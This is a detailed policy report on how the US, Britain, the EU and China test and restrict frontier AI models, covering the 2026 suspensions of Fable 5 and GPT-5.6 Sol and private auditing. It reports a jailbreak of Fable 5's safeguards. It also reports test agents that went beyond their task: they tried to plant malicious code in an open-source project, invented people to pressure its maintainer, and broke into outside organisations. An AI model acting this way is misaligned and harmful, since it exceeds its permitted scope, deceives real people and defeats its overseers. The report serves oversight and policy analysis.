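In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its most capable model, Mythos Preview, from general release. It gave the model only to selected partners so that they could strengthen their defences before similar hacking abilities spread, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Anthropic thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a wider release, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports. By June Mythos had found 23,019 issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity, according to InfoQ (2026).

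Voluntary restraint worked about as well here as anyone could hope, but it depended on one company's judgement. Anthropic decided who got early access, and a rival with a similar model could have sold it to everyone. Over the following months the administration tried to gain some influence over these decisions while keeping its promise not to license AI.

### The order Trump declined to sign

Officials disagreed about how much testing to require. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reports that in early May the White House was considering a plan to make the Pentagon test models used by federal, state and local governments. The Daily Signal's *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats* reports that Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, wanted every developer to go through a safety review before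 releasing a model, much as drug companies do.

In *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*, LaCasse relays a Politico account of three camps. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wanted tighter restrictions on models such as Mythos, while David Sacks, who had stepped down as the president's AI adviser in March, put innovation first. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wanted companies to voluntarily give the government a first look at their models.

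The draft order followed Wiles and Bessent's position. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), two legal scholars writing for Lawfare. "I really thought that could have been a blocker," he said (Insurance Journal, *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked*, 2026). Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reported that Sacks had warned him that voluntary vetting would work as a de facto licensing regime and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory.

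The 90-day review in the draft executive order was probably voluntary, though reports differ. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that a version the White House circulated on 19 May called on developers to submit certain models "at least 90 days" before release, which sounds mandatory. The full draft in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* gives the government access for "up to 90 days", calls the framework voluntary and rules out compulsory licensing. The leaked text is better evidence than a summary, but officials may have circulated more than one version.

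Twelve days later, Trump signed a nearly identical order that cut the 90 days to 30. Sacks's warning about de facto licensing applied equally to the shorter period. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the new order "gets the balance right", and Anthropic also welcomed it.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The order of 2 June 2026 gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to produce a voluntary framework and a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. Officials were also to set the benchmark threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". This definition would exclude a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

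Under the order's text in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines the threshold after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and others. The text is less clear about whether the director also decides if a particular model has crossed it, though press accounts generally assume so. The Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security lead the work. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, has only a consulting role, through NIST, and the order does not mention CAISI.

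A developer that takes part can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. It can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", which get early access in order to protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days of government access come before the model goes to these other partners, and so possibly well before its public release. Suppose a company plans to give a model to partners on 1 March and to the public on 1 April. The government could have access from 30 January, two months before the public. If the company has no partner stage, the 30 days could delay the launch.

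Under the order's licensing clause, officials cannot read the section on frontier models as authorising a compulsory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. The order gives companies no rights they could enforce in court. Another clause expressly preserves the powers agencies have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of these powers ten days after Trump signed the order.

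### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, with strong safeguards, went to the general public, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's cyber defence programme.

Anthropic had taken part in the kind of voluntary testing the administration favoured. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. The administration tried to stop the release anyway and failed, according to an Axios story relayed by 9to5Mac.

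On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred every foreign national from using the two models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Export controls are best known for restricting what companies send abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known US use of export-control powers of this kind.

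Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. An administration official told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. Anthropic later gave a fuller account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which says that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

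Anthropic complied but objected strongly. It called the jailbreak narrow and the vulnerabilities minor, and said that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Its later tests supported its claim that the vulnerabilities were minor. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same ones. All eight models tested could produce the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, which had been on the market for months.

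If those tests are right, the suspension deprived defenders of a useful tool but did little to hinder attackers, who could have used another model. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result, and the government has not published its evidence. The Amazon report could also reasonably have worried officials. If one company could get past the safeguards within days of the launch, others might soon find a more dangerous way through, and even thousands of hours of testing can't rule that out.

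The directive was also a clumsy way to deal with a jailbreak. As Anthropic described it, the directive restricted access by nationality, so an American criminal could legally have kept using Fable 5 while a Canadian hospital could not. Anthropic withdrew the model from everyone only because it couldn't tell which users were American. A company that had checked every customer's nationality could have kept serving Americans without fixing the flaw.

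Nobody had an agreed way of judging how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring a jailbreak on four criteria, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others:

- how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack
- how easily someone can find or obtain it

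On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same things, and fairly low on the second. The proposal serves Anthropic's interests, but with a shared scale the two sides would at least have had to say where they disagreed. Officials might have thought the technique was broader than Anthropic believed, or they might have accepted Anthropic's assessment and wanted a stricter threshold.

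The suspension ended in stages. Sacks wrote publicly that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and that Fable would return as soon as possible. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but did not mention any change for Fable 5 in its letter, according to Fortune (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

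By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and responses. It blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That assessment fits poorly with the government's decision, because the old safeguards were in place when the Commerce Department acted.

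Anthropic also made promises about future models. In a letter seen by Reuters and reported by DW, Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to proactively detect and address security risks. Anthropic publicly committed to give government testers earlier access to its models and their safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for the tests. Some of this continued earlier work, but the company made the new commitments when the government could keep Anthropic's best models off the market.

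### The restriction on GPT-5.6 Sol

While Fable 5 was still unavailable, the White House offices of the national cyber director and the science adviser asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier Axios report that officials had tried to stop Anthropic's release, unless that attempt took some other form.

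OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it began a limited preview of Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model, and two cheaper versions. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it was acting at the government's request and had told officials which partners were taking part. Bloomberg reported that the government had a more active role, with officials approving access customer by customer, according to The Next Web (2026).

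OpenAI added that this should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others who needed them. OpenAI called the preview the best path to a wider release within weeks.

OpenAI concluded that Sol fell short of "Critical", the most dangerous cyber class in its safety framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not put together a complete, working exploit by itself. The government had no public threshold, so outsiders couldn't tell whether officials disagreed with OpenAI's measurements or thought its threshold was too high.

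CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch (*Scoop*, 2026). A White House official rejected that description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies". Quartz (2026) nonetheless reported that the administration had approved the launch, which took place on 9 July.

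| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available before the restriction | To the public, from 9 June | To selected partners, from 9 June | No |
| How the government acted | Export-control directive, 12 June | The same directive | Request to the company, reported on 25 June |
| Access during the restriction | None | Some US organisations, from 26 June | Vetted partners, from 26 June |
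| How it ended | Controls lifted 30 June, access restored 1 July | Controls lifted 30 June, access restored 1 July | Public release on 9 July |

Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, and Sol's public release came 13 days after its preview began. Both periods are shorter than the executive order's 30 days. But a company can plan around a 30-day review it knows about in advance, and neither company knew at the start how long its restriction would last.

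Officials had not finished the new framework, so neither case fairly tested it. A defender of the voluntary approach could argue that the improvised decisions of June show why the country needed an agreed process. OpenAI made a similar point when it asked for a "repeatable process" for future releases.

### The unpublished framework

A White House official said on 3 August that the framework was finished by the deadline, and the administration met with companies the next day to go through it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Semafor reported that those three companies and Meta had not seen details before the meeting. Both reports could be true if the final version differed from the draft.

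The White House had no plans to publish the framework, three sources told Axios (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026), so outsiders know it only from leaks. According to Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026), the framework covers closed (not open-weight) models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks. It does not clearly define either term. During the 30 days, the models would stay in high-security environments with restricted access and detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review.

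The order refers to AI models in general and bases coverage on a cyber test, while the framework's reported definition leaves out open models. This excludes many of the leading Chinese models, whose developers were unlikely to join a voluntary American scheme anyway. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, is quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) as saying that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two of these models. But the exclusion also covers American open models. Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can recall it as Anthropic recalled Fable 5, so a review before release matters more for open models than for closed ones.

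Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testers would then examine something close to what the public would get, rather than a version the company later replaced. But the company would have less time to fix any serious flaw the testers found.

There are reasonable arguments for keeping parts of the scheme secret. If attackers knew exactly what the government tested, they could look for methods it had missed. Developers could also train their models on the questions. If a threshold were published, a company could keep a model just below it, and foreign intelligence services might learn which abilities the NSA takes seriously. According to Gizmodo, similar fears about misuse were behind the June instruction to CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

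These arguments apply to the benchmark and the threshold, which the order lets officials keep classified. They are much weaker reasons for hiding the framework, which the order does not classify. Knowing a company's rights during a review, the rules for logging access or the method for choosing trusted partners would do little to help someone attack a power grid. The official who defended the decision to Axios did not claim otherwise, saying only that the administration had no plans to share everything unclassified with everyone.

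Secrecy also makes it harder for companies to plan. The law firm Latham & Watkins advises developers of models with significant cyber abilities to expect that they will need to ask the government whether they are covered. That may be manageable for OpenAI, which already has staff in regular contact with officials. A smaller company that missed the August meeting would have to decide whether to join a scheme whose terms it doesn't know. Fortune (2026) reported that some smaller developers were unhappy about this.

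The public can't check whether the reviews are strict enough or whether the government treats companies equally. A report carried by the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticises the industry, notes that the leaked contents don't seem to address many of the main worries about AI safety. The administration can't easily rebut this while the text is hidden. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) makes a broader version of the argument, opposing reliance on "institutional faith" in place of evidence that people can verify.

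Publishing the procedure but keeping the test questions and exact thresholds secret would answer most of these objections at little risk. Some details might have to be deleted to protect companies' trade secrets, but the terms of a government programme are not among them.

CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, and the White House does not appear to have released it by early December. The White House has been more open about the voluntary accord that six companies signed on 29 September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the White House announced that the signatories would hire outside auditors by the end of the year and aim to have board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027. Outsiders can at least check whether the companies meet those dates.

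### What did "voluntary" mean in practice?

The White House official was right, in the narrow legal sense, that companies needed no permission. No statute required Anthropic or OpenAI to submit a model for testing, and the June order created no licensing requirement. Anthropic released Fable 5 even though officials had reportedly tried to stop the release.

But the Commerce Department then forced the model off the market within three days. About two weeks later, the White House asked OpenAI to limit Sol. OpenAI had just seen the government shut down a competitor's product, so it had good reason to think that refusing might bring a similar directive. We don't know whether officials threatened one, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to agree, including its stated wish for a phased release. One source told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good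 graces".

Testing was voluntary, but officials could use another power to stop a company from offering a model that worried them. In Fable's case, this worked much like preclearance imposed after release, since Anthropic had to satisfy the Commerce Department before it could put the model back on sale. The process lacked the published standard and the deadline for a government decision that usually make a licensing system tolerable.

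Sacks had feared that voluntary testing would turn into licensing. The suspension suggests that he was right about the danger but wrong about its source. The compulsion came from an older export-control power that the order left untouched, so cancelling the order would not have removed that power. Congress could limit it or replace it with a defined procedure for stopping a release.

Even while objecting to the directive, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A large developer may find such a process easier to handle than a small one would, so Anthropic's support doesn't settle whether the law would be good. The government had already blocked one model, so the choice in June was no longer between voluntary testing and a government that could block models.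 The framework the government finished in August did not tell the public when it would block another.

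## How do Britain, the European Union and China do it?

In June 2026 the United States took a model off the market using an export-control power that wasn't designed for that purpose. Britain, the European Union and China have more settled arrangements, but these arrangements have little in common.

| | Britain | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | None over frontier models | The Commission can demand information and access, order changes and issue fines | Providers must complete an assessment and a filing before a public launch |
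| Access to models | Early and deep, if the developer agrees | A legal right for models on the EU market, but negotiated access so far | Officials question the model before launch |
| Publication | Reports on named models, methods and software | No test results so far | Lists of approved services, but no test results |
| Independence | Part of a government department | Part of the Commission, with an outside scientific panel | An internet regulator under Communist Party leadership |
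| After a bad result | The developer decides what to do | Compulsory fixes, restriction, recall or a fine | No launch until the provider satisfies the regulator |

### Britain's institute

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it answers to ministers. It has no statutory power to demand access to a model, read a developer's internal records or stop a release, so it can test a closed model only if the developer agrees.

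Developers have agreed to quite a lot of government testing. In May 2026 the European Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about Mythos Preview and still had no access, while the British institute had already tested the model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The British institute can't fine companies, so they take little legal risk by letting it test their models.

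But the company can also stop agreeing. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg story, cites a person familiar with the matter who said the institute did not get Mythos 5.1, a later version. The story does not explain why. Anthropic may have made the decision itself or may have been following American restrictions on foreign access. If it was following those restrictions, a British access law would have helped little, because Parliament can't order an American company to break American export rules.

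UK AISI publishes more than the other public testers. Its reports on hacking name the models, give the number of attempts and describe what the simulated networks lack. In August 2026 it also published an account of one of its tests going wrong.

### Agents on the open internet

The test compared an existing simulated network with a new one. Seven models attempted the same kind of hacking challenge over 122 runs in total. To measure the models' maximum capability, the institute gave them access to the live internet and had the developers' cyber classifiers switched off.

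AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, all aimed at real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but admits that in several cases only an alert human prevented it.

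These agents used internet access that the testers had given them, rather than escaping from a sandbox, and nobody had told them to leave real people alone. Some of the instructions were also faulty and would lead an agent to conclude wrongly that it had to go beyond the intended task to solve the challenge. But faulty instructions don't explain everything, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed.

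By these figures, Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, or 3%. Neither figure is a reliable guide to the rate elsewhere. The runs were not independent, since one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Most of the actions also came from one sustained effort by a single agent. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the institute still considers this its clearest example of an agent keeping up potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without being specifically told to.

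The institute doesn't know when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. If they thought the whole internet was part of the exercise, their behaviour is weaker evidence of a willingness to deceive. It would still be dangerous, because an agent that can't tell a simulation from the real world may do the same thing when it is deployed.

The incident supports the case for public testing, since a government laboratory found a new kind of behaviour and made it public. It also shows that public testing can create risks. The activity began on 25 July, but general security monitoring did not detect it until 28 July. Staff contained it within about an hour of noticing. The institute has promised to watch its tests as they run and to restrict internet access, and it plans to have METR review the incident. It is still working with Anthropic and OpenAI to understand the causes,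 but neither company is legally required to change its model in response.

### Should Britain have a law?

On 14 September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator. Its inquiry examined what regulation might be needed to protect human rights as AI spreads, according to UK Parliament's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that Britain has at least 13 regulators whose work touches on AI, but none dedicated to it.

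The opposing view has support in Parliament too. In a June debate (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 4th June 2026*, 2026), the Conservative peer Lord Harper rejected a single AI regulator, preferring that existing regulators apply common principles in their own fields. Like the similar American proposal, this approach suits products with a definite use better than general-purpose models. And regulators told the committee in February that legal powers alone would not be enough.

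The committee's proposal goes well beyond testing for dangerous capabilities. A much shorter law could give UK AISI only a right of access to frontier models. The governing Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the companies building the most powerful models, but its policy update of 7 September 2026 listed no bill on them. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness expected the promised bill to be very narrow, because ministers had said it would cover "tomorrow's models, not today's".

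### What the EU requires

The EU AI Act gives providers of every general-purpose model some duties, such as documenting the model and summarizing its training data. It adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that their failures could do large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can designate others.

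Companies can work out for themselves whether they cross this line, which they can't do with the classified American threshold. But the EU line is based on how much computing went into a model, which doesn't directly measure what the model can do. A smaller model that was unusually good at hacking would fall outside the presumption until the Commission noticed it.

A provider that knows it is developing such a model has to notify the Commission. It then has to evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, and reduce the systemic risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) says the Commission's list of risks includes chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, hacking, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

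The EU's AI Act leaves much of the detail to the 2025 Code of Practice. A company that signs the code's safety chapter commits to writing down in advance which risks it will not accept. It also sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each covered model and, with some exceptions, brings in outside evaluators. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and find its own way to show that it does. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

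Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that under this system companies still largely decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. The AI Office could get every document it asks for and still be checking a company against the company's own standards. She proposes a public classification of these choices, so that companies would have to reveal them even if they remained free to choose differently.

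### What the Commission can do, and what it has done

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties, through a series of steps:

1. The AI Office demands documents and other information from the provider.
2. If the information is insufficient, or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself and require access for that purpose.
3. If the evaluation raises a serious concern, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk.
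4. It can also require the provider to restrict the model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it.

EU fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). A company with an annual turnover of €20 billion would therefore risk a fine of up to €600 million. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that refusing an information request can itself lead to a fine.

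None of this amounts to preclearance. The European Commission calls technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where these discussions are not sufficient, according to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

So far, the Commission is known to have taken only the first step, requesting information. It sent its first formal requests in late August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set asked leading developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

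The safety questions became urgent over the summer, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models got into three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

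On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them, which incidents had affected Europe and what the companies had changed. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies reported incidents but the Commission had learned of some from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A duty to report incidents can't fix that, because companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

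The EU's AI Act may not cover these incidents. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers agents that escape from a test. If they are right, an unreleased model could break into a European company without breaching the Act. Punto Informatico reports that a Commission official said the rules don't apply during testing, but do once a model gets out and affects the EU market. On that reading, regulators couldn't use the Act to inspect the sandbox before an escape. Neither reading makes the Act a good way to prevent accidents, although the Commission is already asking companies how secure their test environments are.

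By early December the Commission had not announced any fine, compulsory evaluation of a frontier model or restriction on one. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, so this isn't evidence that the powers don't work.

### Who tests models for the Commission?

The AI Office has the legal authority to test frontier models, but it does not yet appear to have a working laboratory for them. In September 2026, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was still building secure environments where it could test models itself.

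The clearest case of hands-on testing is that of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which began testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, more than three months after Anthropic first proposed giving it access. The two sides argued about the type and scope of access, and the American export controls caused further delay. ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1 either. The Commission credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic for ENISA's access, which suggests that it negotiated for the model rather than using its new power to demand one.

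Even that power might not have applied to Mythos, because the Act covers models that a company places on the EU market and Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected partners. The Commission may therefore have the least authority over the models that worry officials most.

The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and in 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of outside technical help with AI safety. Its lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University, supports the AI Office's work on testing. A scientific panel of 60 outside experts can alert the office to systemic risks, and it contributed questions to the office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. But at its second regular meeting, on 23 November, the panel was still defining the scope of its work on evaluations, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular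 meeting*.

Staffing is another constraint on the EU's AI Office, which was adding 38 people as enforcement began, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press story. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

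Finland and Estonia want the EU to have an independent ability to evaluate the most advanced models, and Hungary wants a team of security-cleared evaluators, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. EU leaders held their first long discussion of AI in November and will discuss it again on 5 February 2027, as The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* reports.

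### China's test before launch

China comes closest of the three to preclearance. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a category that covers most chatbots, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Legally this is a filing rather than a licence, but in practice a company waits for the regulator to accept it before launching.

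In China, the company does the assessment itself or hires someone to do it, and officials then run their own checks. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that the regulator's local offices were asking companies' models large batches of questions, many about politically sensitive subjects. By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted filings for 302 services. It publishes the names of these services but not their results.

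A Chinese technical document from 2024, TC260-003, sets out what companies should test. It lists 31 risks in five groups, and a national standard in force since November 2025 takes much the same approach. The assessor draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample of legitimate questions on sensitive subjects such as Chinese history and religion. The last rule is sensible because without it a model could pass by refusing everything.

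The first group of risks, breaches of "core socialist values", includes calls to overthrow the socialist system and damage to the country's image, but also terrorism and violence. Other groups cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights and inaccurate answers. Any government might want some of these protections for users. But outsiders can't tell whether a model that passes is safe, politically obedient or both, because the regulator publishes nothing that would show which. The United States also mixes politics with testing when CAISI checks Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, though a bad score doesn't stop anyone from using a model.

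The Chinese tests barely cover the dangers that most concern UK AISI. Under the 2024 document, companies should pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it sets no pass mark for any of these. A pass rate of 90% or 95% suits ordinary content moderation much better than rare, catastrophic failures. If a model refuses 95% of requests for help with a weapon, an attacker who keeps trying will get help after about 20 attempts on average.

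The rules also exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the Chinese public, so they do not clearly cover internal use or the release of open weights abroad. Some Chinese researchers test for severe risks. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, published tests of hacking, biological risk and self-replication in 2025. But the published filing rules do not make a launch depend on such tests.

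### The international network

Governments have tried to pool some of this work. In November 2024 they founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. China is not a member. In the network's first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the results. Later exercises tested models' safeguards in ten languages and checked agents for fraud, data leaks and hacking. The network can't demand a model or punish a company. But if its members test in the same way, a regulator such as the AI Office could more easily rely on results from a laboratory such as UK AISI.

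### Testing without power, and power without testing

Suppose a new model had a flaw that let anyone use it to break into hospital computer systems. UK AISI would have a good chance of finding the flaw if the developer had shared the model. It could then tell the developer, warn ministers and publish a report, but the developer could release the model anyway. The EU's AI Office could order the developer to fix the flaw or leave the EU market. But it would be much less likely than UK AISI to find the flaw itself, and would probably learn of it from the developer, an outside researcher or a newspaper.

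China has officials who test models, and it has the power to stop a model. It might miss the flaw too, though, because its published tests concentrate on the content of a model's answers.

Giving one body both the expertise and the power might damage the expertise. Developers switch off safeguards and discuss unfinished models with UK AISI partly because it can't punish them for what it finds. If it could, their lawyers would probably tell them to share less. This worry is reasonable, but relying on goodwill has limits too. UK AISI did not get the latest version of Mythos, and the AI Office did not get adequate documents about the summer's incidents. One way to reduce the conflict would be to require developers to give the testers access while leaving any penalty to a separate authority.

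Testing ability probably takes longer to build than a legal right of access. Parliament could give UK AISI that right in a single session, but the Commission can't create a team of experienced hackers and virologists through legislation. Even so, the British government has had its testers since 2023 and still hasn't introduced the law it promised.

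## Could private auditors do the testing instead?

Britain's government testers have no legal power over developers, while the EU has that power but employs few testers. A government in either position could decide what developers have to show and leave the checking to private bodies. Financial auditing in the United States already works roughly this way. Listed companies must by law publish accounts, private accountants check them, and a board under government oversight inspects the accountants.

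A government might require a developer to show that it tested whether a new AI model could help someone make biological weapons, and that the model's safeguards held up against skilled attackers. A private firm would check these claims, and the government would oversee the firm. The government would need fewer hackers and virologists on staff, but it would still need enough expertise to recognise a bad audit.

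In January 2026, a former OpenAI policy chief launched a non-profit institute to call for independent safety audits, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). By the end of September, Illinois had required audits of the largest developers, California had passed two laws on auditors, and six companies had promised at the White House to bring in outside auditors.

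### Evaluating, auditing and certifying

People often use "audit" for three different jobs. Suppose a developer promises to hold back any model that completes more than half of a set of weapons-related tasks. An evaluator tests a new model and finds that it completes 60% of the tasks. An auditor checks the developer's records to see whether it ran the tests it promised, reported the score honestly and held the model back. A certifier compares the evidence with a standard and formally declares that the model or the developer meets it.

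If the developer had set its limit at 70%, it could have released the same model and still passed the audit. An audit against a company's own rules shows whether the company follows them, but the rules may be too weak. An evaluation can reveal the dangerous ability but gives little evidence of how carefully the company will test its next model.

Certifying is the hardest of these jobs, because the certifier has to decide what is good enough. There is no settled standard for frontier models, and no test can show that a model is safe. An auditor could defensibly certify that a company followed a particular procedure, but not that its model is safe.

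### California's two laws

California's SB 813, which became law on 9 September 2026, lets the state designate "independent verification organizations", private auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary, and the enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require developers to hire these auditors. A developer that wants an audit can choose the auditor and pay it at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Their contract determines what the auditor gets to see. Designated auditors must send the state a yearly report on their methods and any changes in their funding, but the law doesn't require anyone to publish an audit's findings.

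A bad audit has no automatic consequence either. If someone later sues over harm from an AI system, a court can treat the fact that an audit took place as relevant but not conclusive. The 2025 version of the bill would have given developers with a private certificate a strong defence against some civil claims, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Lawmakers were probably right to drop that defence, since it would have given developers a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. But dropping it also removed the main reason for developers to take part.

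AB 1405, signed the same day, regulates the auditors. From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits of an AI system's compliance with California law must first join a public registry. The auditor gives its report to the company it audited, and the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) mentions no duty to publish it. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry or refer it to the attorney general.

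An auditor is also not allowed to seek a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have extended that ban for 12 months afterwards and barred auditors from examining a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law replaced these fixed periods with a general ban on relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair independence, so an auditor might be able to apply for a job with the company days after finishing the audit.

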